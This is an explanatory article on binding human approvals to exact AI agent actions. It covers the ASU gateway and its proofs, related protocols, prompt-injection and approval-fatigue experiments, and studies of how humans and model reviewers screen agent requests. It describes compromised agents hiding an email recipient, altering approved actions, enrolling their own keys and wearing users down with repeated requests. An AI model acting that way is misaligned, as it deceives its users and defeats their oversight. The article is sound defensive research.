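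The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says the signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of Bybit's wallets. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said afterwards that every signer had seen the correct address on the screen, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. But the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

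In the Bybit theft, the signers were genuine and signed the transaction that ran, but the display showed them altered information. Requiring several signers is a form of separation of duty, but it added little here because they all relied on that same information. Their hardware wallets could have served as a second source. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports an analyst's view that they signed without verifying the full details on those wallets.

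### Why agents make this harder

Weng distinguishes approving an agent's action from signing with a hardware wallet. When someone signs with a wallet, the suspect component is the computer, which passes on data that somebody else defined, whereas the suspect component in an agent system is often the one that writes the description of the action. Trusted code outside the agent therefore has to observe the real action and describe it independently.

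The second difference is that the person may not understand the real action. A payment has a payee and an amount, which trusted code can display almost as they are, but a programming agent's action might be a long command that runs another file. Trusted code then has to work out what the command does without relying on the agent's explanation.

### How ASU describes and signs an action

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design called Agent Step-Up (ASU). Step-up authentication means asking for extra proof when a transaction is risky. In ASU, a program called the *gateway* runs on a separate computer and holds the credentials for services such as email and payments. The agent has only a token that identifies its session, so it has to ask the gateway to act.

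In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to email the file report.txt to their boss with the subject "Weekly report". The agent sends the gateway a tool call, written

q = (tool, args, ctx)

Here *tool* is the name of the function the agent wants to use, *args* is its arguments, such as the recipient and subject, and *ctx* is the context, including the user, the session and the time. The gateway turns the call into a description in a standard form:

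Δ = Canon(q)

The function Canon produces this description, written Δ (delta). Among other things, Canon puts email addresses in lower case, writes file locations out in full and lists every recipient. The agent may send an explanation with the call, but the gateway leaves it out of Δ.

The gateway then calculates a fingerprint of the description:

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, is a standard for writing structured data in exactly one way. SHA-256 converts the resulting text into a 256-bit number called a digest. Without JCS, two programs could write the same fields in a different order and get different digests. Any change to the text, even one added recipient, changes the digest. Nobody can practically find two texts with the same digest, so h identifies this exact email.

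The gateway's policy decides whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask the user. If it asks, the process continues like this:

1. The gateway stores Δ and gives the agent an identifier for the pending approval.
2. It sends an approval page directly to the user's phone, with a card drawn from Δ.
3. If the user agrees, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that includes h.
4. The gateway checks the signature with the user's public key.
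5. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the Δ it stored.

The challenge c combines h with four other values:

c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, id, n, g}))

The tag is a fixed label for this version of the protocol, *id* is the approval's identifier, and *n* is a random number used once. If the user also gives a standing permission for similar actions, the last value, *g*, is the digest of that permission; otherwise it is empty. The gateway writes the permission itself and always specifies the recipient and account. An ordinary passkey signature over *c* therefore also serves as a signature over the action.

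Step 5 prevents changes to the action after the user has seen it. The gateway uses its stored copy of the email, so the agent can't substitute a new version. If the agent resubmits the email with different details, the digests don't match and nothing runs. If it presents the same approval twice, the second attempt fails.

### The email with a hidden recipient

Suppose someone has compromised the agent, and it adds a blind copy to an outside address but describes the rest of the email truthfully. If the agent wrote the approval card, the user would read that it was sending report.txt to the boss with the subject "Weekly report", as requested, and would see no sign of the blind copy.

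The title of ASU's card lists both recipients, and a risk note below it gives the number of recipients. The agent's sentence appears in a separate box, with a warning that the agent wrote it and it may be false.

A card drawn from Δ can still look misleading, because the agent chooses the values inside Δ. The gateway therefore puts quotation marks around text, makes invisible characters visible, shortens very long values with a warning, and keeps names that the agent invented away from the card's own headings. Two different actions must always produce different cards, so the card for the bakery's payment would list the account number as well as the mill's name.

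These steps take little computing time. The gateway typically answers a request in 3.5 milliseconds and checks a signature in 3.4. It is harder to ensure that every consequential action goes through the gateway, including payments made on the bank's website. The bank could ensure this for those payments by running the gateway itself.

### Three hypotheses behind the proofs

Kodathala and colleagues used the protocol checker Tamarin to test ASU against a fully hostile agent that sees every signature. Tamarin verified that an action runs only if the human approved that action first, no matter how many sessions the agent opens. It also verified that each approval is used at most once, and that anyone with the user's public key can check which digest her device signed.

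The first of these guarantees depends on three hypotheses, H1, H2 and H3. Tamarin found an attack each time one of them was removed.

| Hypothesis | What can happen without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| H1: the human decides from the card's trusted fields, not the agent's explanation | She approves a payment of 500 to an attacker because the agent called it 5 to Alice | Her signature covers the real payment |
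| H2: only the device's holder can enrol a user's first passkey | The agent enrols its own key and approves its own requests | Each approval works only once |
| H3: the approval page shows the card that matches the challenge | The page shows one action and gets a signature for another | The signature proves which digest the device signed |

H3 is necessary because a passkey device doesn't display the challenge. ASU keeps the approval page out of the agent's reach by serving it from the gateway, but someone who took over the gateway could still mislead the user. Bybit's signers similarly trusted their wallet software to show them the real transaction. The proof can't support H1 either, because H1 concerns how people make decisions.

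The same analysis shows what each part of the design contributes. When the passkey approved a session instead of a digest, each approval could still be used only once, but it no longer guaranteed which action ran. When the agent wrote the card, the signature still matched the action, but the human might have meant to approve something else. When the researchers removed the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use guarantee failed. All 53 statements they checked came out as expected, including those that were supposed to fail.

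The model leaves out some details. It makes no claim, for example, about free text that a standing permission allows the agent to vary.

### Tests with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues used programs, and later language models, in place of human approvers in their experiments, so none of the results measure how often a person would notice an attack.

One experiment tested nine kinds of approval, each lacking a different property, on the same gateway in 27,108 scripted trials. An attack counted as successful only if a mock record of completed actions showed that it had taken effect.

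Four of the attacks began after the user had approved an action. The agent changed the action, reused an old approval, applied a standing permission to a new recipient, or relied on a file link that somebody had redirected. All four succeeded every time when the approval was tied only to a session. None succeeded against ASU, as the researchers expected, because binding an approval to the exact action removes these options. One-time codes didn't stop the agent from changing the action, because a code doesn't specify which action it approves.

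Binding doesn't help if the user approves a false description. One test of this used 609 combinations of a user's task and a planted instruction from AgentDojo. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the attacker's action. The attack succeeded in 54% of cases when the agent wrote the card, and in 3% with ASU's trusted card. The successful attacks with the trusted card all involved actions that the policy allowed without asking the user, such as fetching a web page.

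The 3% is a best case. The simulated approver compared the whole card with the gateway's own description of the action that the user's task implied, which the researchers admit is circular and more thorough than any person would be. They also simulated an approver who believed any agent text on the screen. The attack then succeeded in 54% of cases with either design, so the trusted card made no difference. When they removed the agent's explanation from ASU's card, the rate fell to 5%. These results show the effect of losing H1 and are a good reason to leave the explanation out.

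Another test compared ASU's full card with one that showed only the payee and amount. The gateway still bound every detail, the agent described its actions honestly, and the simulated approver sometimes overlooked differences. Attacks succeeded in 20% of cases with the short card and 6% with the full one. The short card couldn't show changed email text or an extra recipient, so the two details that European law requires on a payment screen are too few for agents that do other work.

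### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send their requests to a language model for approval. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled them. Each model judged every request from the agent's description alone, from the trusted card alone, and from both together. They collected 6,120 decisions.

The models refused 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted card. The weakest model refused 90% with the card, while the best refused only 52% with the description. In the email example, all 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description. One wrote, "The action matches the user's request exactly." All 15 refused the request when they read the trusted card.

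Better models couldn't have fixed the low score, because some attacks had exactly the same description as a harmless request. The models caught 96% of attacks that used a lookalike web address, because the agent's description repeated the address. Adding the agent's explanation to the trusted card had almost no effect on these models, though it did affect the simulated approver who believed the explanation.

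The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they had only the description. Most of these refusals came from the test's design, which used placeholders such as "<report placeholder>" instead of real message text, and the card displayed them. The models cited a placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the refusal rate would be about 2%. The placeholders don't explain the high detection rate, which would still be 92% if every attack refusal that cited a placeholder were counted as a miss.

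These percentages are a rough guide because they come from only 34 requests, all written by the researchers. Still, they show that the source of the description can matter more than the choice of model.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

A paused agent often resumes when some program sends it the value "true". Kodathala and colleagues examined the practical effects of this in ten *runtimes*, the software that developers use to run agents. They tested nine and reviewed the code of the tenth. Some runtimes offer more than one way to ask for approval and one offers none, so the counts refer to approval mechanisms, not runtimes.

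Of the eight systems in which binding could be measured, three ensured that the approved action was the one that ran. A fourth did so as long as no one could alter its stored sessions. In the other four, something could change the action after approval, such as the program that resumed the run.

The researchers could test whether approvals were single-use in seven runtimes. Two asked again for every action. In the other five, an approval could take effect twice if someone restored an earlier saved state. The researchers could test repeated requests in seven runtimes, and none limited how many an agent could make in one run. They found no runtime that produces a signed record an outsider could verify, although they based this on reading the software's documentation and code.

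The audit leaves out commercial programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It also measures default behavior, and a careful developer could close several of the gaps, for instance by giving each approval a single-use number and letting only a trusted service resume the run. One runtime's newest release still had a weakness that another research team had already published.

### Two designs in which the user signs

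Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that others had already published the idea of tying a signature to one agent action. They consider the SUDP protocol (Yu, Geng and colleagues, *SUDP*, 2026) the earlier work closest to their own.

SUDP addresses the risk of agents holding passwords and access tokens. If an agent has a token for the user's account, one successful prompt injection can give an attacker lasting access. In SUDP, the agent proposes an operation *o* and the user signs its digest H(*o*) together with a fresh random value. This signed grant also carries the key that unlocks the stored password or token. A third party, the *custodian*, unlocks the password or token, carries out the operation and returns only the result, so even a completely compromised agent can only propose operations.

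Yu and colleagues list seven security properties and argue that SUDP satisfies six. The seventh, protection from someone who can read the custodian's memory during an operation, needs special hardware. They compare SUDP with dynamic linking, but note that banking procedures are designed for customers who deal directly with a trusted program, not through an agent. SUDP doesn't specify how the user's screen should describe the operation. It also allows the signer to be another agent with delegated authority, so a service that requires a human's approval has to check whose key it accepts.

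Google's Agent Payments Protocol is for purchases, which the user approves by signing a digital statement called a *mandate*. She can sign one for a particular shopping cart, or an open one that limits what the agent can buy while she is away. Kodathala and colleagues tried several ways of changing what a mandate covered, and the reference software rejected them all.

The protocol's sample approval card is weaker because it shows a name that the merchant chose, while the mandate identifies the merchant by an ID. Two different merchants could therefore look the same to the user. A spending limit across several purchases also works only if the developer keeps a running total. Both weaknesses lie in sample code or in work left to developers, and the specification already calls for a trusted display.

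*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) points out that false catalogue data or messages can mislead the agent before the user signs, so a valid set of mandates can authorise a purchase she didn't intend. It identifies 48 threats to the protocol and rates eight as high in at least one type of deployment. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines the protocol and three others, and Kodathala and colleagues report that it found inconsistencies across them.

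### Three designs without the user's signature

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a toolkit for controlling agents that can require several people to approve an action. In June, the project adopted ADR 0030, an Architecture Decision Record (a document that sets out a design choice). Like ASU, the design calculates a digest of the whole action, accepts each approval only once and refuses to act if any check fails. It also does not count a language model's opinion as human approval.

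Kodathala and colleagues call it the strongest design by others that they tested. Their attempts to change an approved action failed. They also found that software in another programming language could calculate a different digest for some decimal numbers, which would block a valid approval but not permit a false one. ADR 0030 leaves the display and any separate device to whoever uses the toolkit. The user doesn't sign the action, so an auditor has to trust the system that recorded her answer.

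*Consent Integrity*, Weng's design for programming agents, requires trusted code to describe the real action, including the facts that matter for security, show the description where the agent can't alter or answer it, and run only what the user approved. The prototype produces the descriptions and ties approvals to commands. Weng assumes the rest, including that the agent can't bypass the system.

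Since no program can explain every command, the prototype labels a command as uninspectable if it can't work out what the command does. Weng tested this on two public collections. Of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, 10.0% passed without a warning. Of 28,798 examples of normal use, the prototype labelled 87.0% uninspectable. Both results depend on a list of trusted programs. A longer list produces fewer warnings but lets more misuse through. This trade-off is much less of a problem for payments because the details that matter are easier to identify.

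*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to browsers. The browser reads the recipient and amount from the form that the agent is about to submit, because an attacker can write anything on the button. It shows them in its own interface, outside the web page. When the form goes out, the browser checks it again and stops the submission if the recipient or amount has changed.

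In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step and 72% when the approval repeated the button's label. No attacks succeeded with the card, and the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with it and 80% without it. But the "human" was a program that refused every action the card marked as high-risk, so the 0% attack success rate assumes a perfectly attentive user.

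Another problem for the bakery is that the card marks a payment as high-risk if the user's instruction didn't mention the amount. If the owner says only "pay the flour mill", the $1,240 comes from the invoice, so a genuine payment would get the same warning as a fraudulent one.

These designs all bind an approval to an action, but they differ in the evidence they produce and in what they leave to someone else.

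| Design | Does the user sign the action? | Is the answer given outside the agent's computer? | Does trusted code draw the description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SUDP | Yes, as specified | Yes, as specified | Not covered |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Yes | Yes | Only in sample code |
| ADR 0030 | No | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| Consent Integrity | No | Assumed | Yes, in a prototype |
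| Verifiable Action Card | No | No | Yes |

If an agent might control the whole laptop, the bakery's bank would need a yes in every column. The Verifiable Action Card would still be useful against a malicious web page, the attacker Irshad and colleagues had in mind.

### When the same action has a different effect

A call can run exactly as approved and still have an effect the user didn't approve. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning workshop, calls this *stale consent*. Suppose the user approves an email to her list of suppliers, and someone adds a competitor to the list before the email goes out. The call still uses the address she approved, but the email now also reaches the competitor. The paper proposes rehearsing a risky action to see what effect it would have, then asking the user to approve that effect.

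ASU deals with part of this problem by resolving file locations and links before it calculates the digest. It can't do the same for a mailing list that another company manages. The gateway would need access to the list of members, or the email service would have to check the members just before sending.

Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. The owner might let her agent read the wage records and email her accountant, but forbid it to send wages to anyone outside the bakery. An approval card for the email would show the right recipient and the exact text, but she might not realise that the figures came from the wage records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the card quote her original restriction, show the exact action and explain what it would do when combined with earlier steps. The card should also link each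 claim to the recorded events that support it and show where evidence is missing. The trusted code has to record what the agent has already read, because a digest of the email alone doesn't include that history.

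## Do people check what they approve?

A protected phone can prove that the bakery owner approved one exact payment, but it can't make her check that the account number on its screen is the one she meant to pay. In studies of bank customers, programmers and ordinary computer users, many people approved something wrong or dangerous even though the screen described it correctly.

### Altered account numbers

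Banks faced this problem when they began confirming payments by text message. The customer enters a payment on her computer, and the bank texts her the details it received along with a one-time code. If malicious software has changed the account number, the text shows the changed number. She is supposed to check the details and type in the code only if they are right.

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) concluded that this kind of confirmation stops some attacks but leaves other obvious ones open. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that in the experiment, about 21% of attacks succeeded when half the digits in the account number were different, and 61% succeeded when only one digit in eight was different.

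The texts were accurate and arrived on a separate device, so a more secure channel wouldn't have helped the people who missed the change. AlZomai told iTnews, in *Web banking risk down to human error*, that the threat had more to do with human error and usability than with any technical problem. Longer account numbers probably make such errors more likely, and an international one can have around 30 characters.

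Alzomai and colleagues proposed that the customer photograph the payment on her computer screen and have her phone check it against the bank's text. In 60 attempts by twelve people, the phone read the details correctly 49 times. Phone cameras have improved since, but the method still suits the bakery poorly because the owner's agent copies the account number from an invoice. A match between the laptop and the text would show only that both have the invoice's number. Comparing that number with the account the owner paid last month would be more informative.

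### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of approval prompts for AI agents. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions and sorts them into safe and risky ones. Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier did this at least as well as the user.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

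The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out all four outcomes:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

As a second filter for routine commands, the testers added almost nothing to auto mode. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode stopped alone.

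The trial has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when a bad command threatens their own files. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also makes the product that did well. Still, the bad commands were meant to be obvious, and these limits seem unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

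Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gave an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful user would also approve. The trial is better evidence because the correct response was to refuse.

### Actions the user never asked for

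People do better with fewer, plainer prompts, though not as well as one might hope. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages.

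Yan compared three groups of participants. The first was asked to approve each action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third wrote four rules in advance, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
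|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. The difference between this group and the one asked to approve every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model-review group was not after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups reported feeling in control.

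Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. When the agent offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, which wasn't part of the task, 88% of the participants who were asked to approve each action said yes. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Those who approved the call may have read the prompt and thought a call sounded useful. Yan counts any action beyond the task as overreach, so the study measures how well people hold an agent to its instructions, which depends only partly on attention.

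### Looking without finding the fault

Reading the prompt may not be enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without causing an error message. The researchers tracked where participants looked as well as what they did. Participants who missed the silent faults were often highly confident. They ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the faults, or saw evidence of them and misread it.

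A designer can't tell whether someone has checked a request by timing how long they look at the approval card, or by asking them. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of software practitioners reported paying close attention to permission requests. But one interviewee admitted to often approving them without much thought, "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

When an agent works through a screen, the web page it is using may be designed to mislead. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who watched such an agent and could approve or veto its actions, and found no earlier work on how to oversee an agent on a deceptive page. A user who watches the agent sees the same misleading button it does. A trusted card avoids that problem, but the user still has to read it.

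*Stop Pressing 1*, a 2026 conference poster by Sabri, proposes a more direct measure of checking. Before approving, the user types what she expects the agent to do, and the researchers compare her prediction with what it does. They also count how often she objects to harmless requests, so that the measure doesn't reward refusing everything. The poster doesn't give results.

### Habit and fatigue

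Attention also declines with repetition. In Anthropic's trial, the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar decline over months. It studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before a project accepts them. The data covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in total. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Requests for changes fell by half, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on the code.

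Better code could explain the rise in approvals, as the paper acknowledges, because the agents received updates during those months. Yu and colleagues think habit is more likely, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults. Even at its highest, the approval rate for the agents' pull requests was only 42%.

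Some users respond to fatigue by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them, including 80 where the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

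### Repeated requests

A compromised agent could exploit fatigue by asking for approval repeatedly until the user says yes. Attackers with a stolen password already do this by sending repeated login approval requests to the owner's phone.

Kodathala and colleagues tested this attack on their approval gateway, using a program in place of the human approver. The program compared the main details of each request with the task and missed differences at rates the researchers had assumed, such as one time in five for a slightly altered email address. Without limits on requests, the attack always succeeded. With limits, the gateway allowed six calls a minute in each session and one pending request at a time, merged identical requests, and locked the agent out after three refusals. The attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

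Simple arithmetic shows why a limit on refusals helps less than it seems to. If an approver wrongly accepts a false request one time in five, the chance that she accepts at least one of three is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Nobody has run the test with human approvers, so people could make mistakes more or less often than one time in five. If the testers in Anthropic's trial are typical, the rate is probably higher.

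Every request in this attack can be accurate. The owner's phone can show the right account number each time, and her signature can cover exactly the payment that goes through. Binding and trusted displays therefore don't stop the attack, and the limits only reduce how many chances the agent gets.

### Asking only when it matters

One response to these results is to ask for approval less often and save the user's attention for actions that are serious or hard to undo. Sandboxes make this possible for many routine commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that letting sandboxed commands run without approval cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The paper warns that other ways to reduce prompts, such as "always allow", quietly increase what the agent can do without permission.

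Users also seem more willing to reject plans than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. The figures show that the same people who click through commands will stop an agent when the question concerns something they have an opinion about. This doesn't mean they check plans 13 times as carefully, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

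*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) found a similar preference in interviews with 17 experienced developers. Besides monitoring agents as they worked and reviewing the results, the developers set limits beforehand and planned the work with the agent.

A rule that limits when to ask for approval may leave out important actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions in which each prompt made the approver more likely to accept the next one. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. Asking only about amounts of money and new payees brought the rate to 31%, slightly better than asking about everything. Attacks using actions that no longer needed approval accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The ranking of these policies depends on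 the assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation can't settle how often a real product should ask.

A rule that checks each action separately can also miss harm that accumulates. In the same tests, a large payment split into small ones always got through when the gateway had no limit on the total, and never did when it had one.

In Yan's study, the group with model review had 10 prompts instead of 18 but didn't block more of the unrequested actions. An 11-minute session may be too short for fatigue to matter, which would hide the main benefit of asking less. Fatigue could matter more for a bakery owner who uses her agent all year. If her phone asked only about new accounts and unusually large amounts, she might get a few requests a month and have time to look up each one.

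### Letting a model review instead

The stronger response is to stop asking the human for most approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode.

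Anthropic also supports the change with evidence from real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the trial because users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each, and because a model graded the harm.

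Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in auto mode on 72 scenarios in which outside content was designed to mislead the agent, and no attack succeeded. The models themselves account for most of this result, since only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode. The reviewer in Codex made a larger difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

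A model reviewer doesn't get tired, and on this evidence it is better than a person at screening the commands a programming agent runs all day. Its accuracy depends on the information it gets, though, and the fifteen models that Kodathala and colleagues tested missed most attacks when they had only the agent's own description. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

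### What a model's verdict is evidence of

Suppose a model reviews the owner's payment to the flour mill and allows it because the account, the amount and the invoice all match. But the last delivery was damp, and that morning the owner had decided to withhold the money until the mill replaced it. The model made no mistake about the information it had, but it allowed a payment she hadn't agreed to.

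A reviewer predicts whether an action is safe or whether the user would want it, while an approval is a decision by someone entitled to make it. In the example, the bank doesn't have the owner's permission until she approves the payment, however accurately a model can predict her answer. If the reviewer signs its verdict, the signature shows which reviewer allowed the payment.

The owner could authorise the model in advance, for example to approve payments of up to $500 to suppliers she has paid before. Her signature on that instruction would be evidence that she accepted those limits. Together with the model's verdict, it might satisfy a bank for small payments. The signature wouldn't show that she had seen any particular payment, and a payment outside the limits would still need her approval.

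Human approval is worth requiring even though people are poor at catching bad requests, because it creates a record of the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a design common to the major agent platforms, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after a human makes an explicit, recorded decision. If a payment goes wrong, that record helps establish whether the owner, the bank or the maker of the agent should be held responsible.

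But a signature can also make someone responsible for a mistake she had little chance of catching. Similarly, banks normally assume that customers are responsible for payments they confirm with a texted code. Alzomai and colleagues argued that this is unreasonable if a significant share of customers can't use the method correctly.

A product can have a model screen every action and have the human sign only for the few that commit her to something serious. The model then does most of the checking, and the signature records her decision.

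### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but that oversight would not establish who approved a payment. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

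The Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants could count as high-risk, but one that only pays a bakery's suppliers ordinarily wouldn't.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

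Article 14 doesn't require a human to approve each action, and it doesn't require a signature or other proof that one did. Its closest requirement covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. But the Act doesn't specify how the logs should show that the people themselves confirmed it, rather than software using their accounts.
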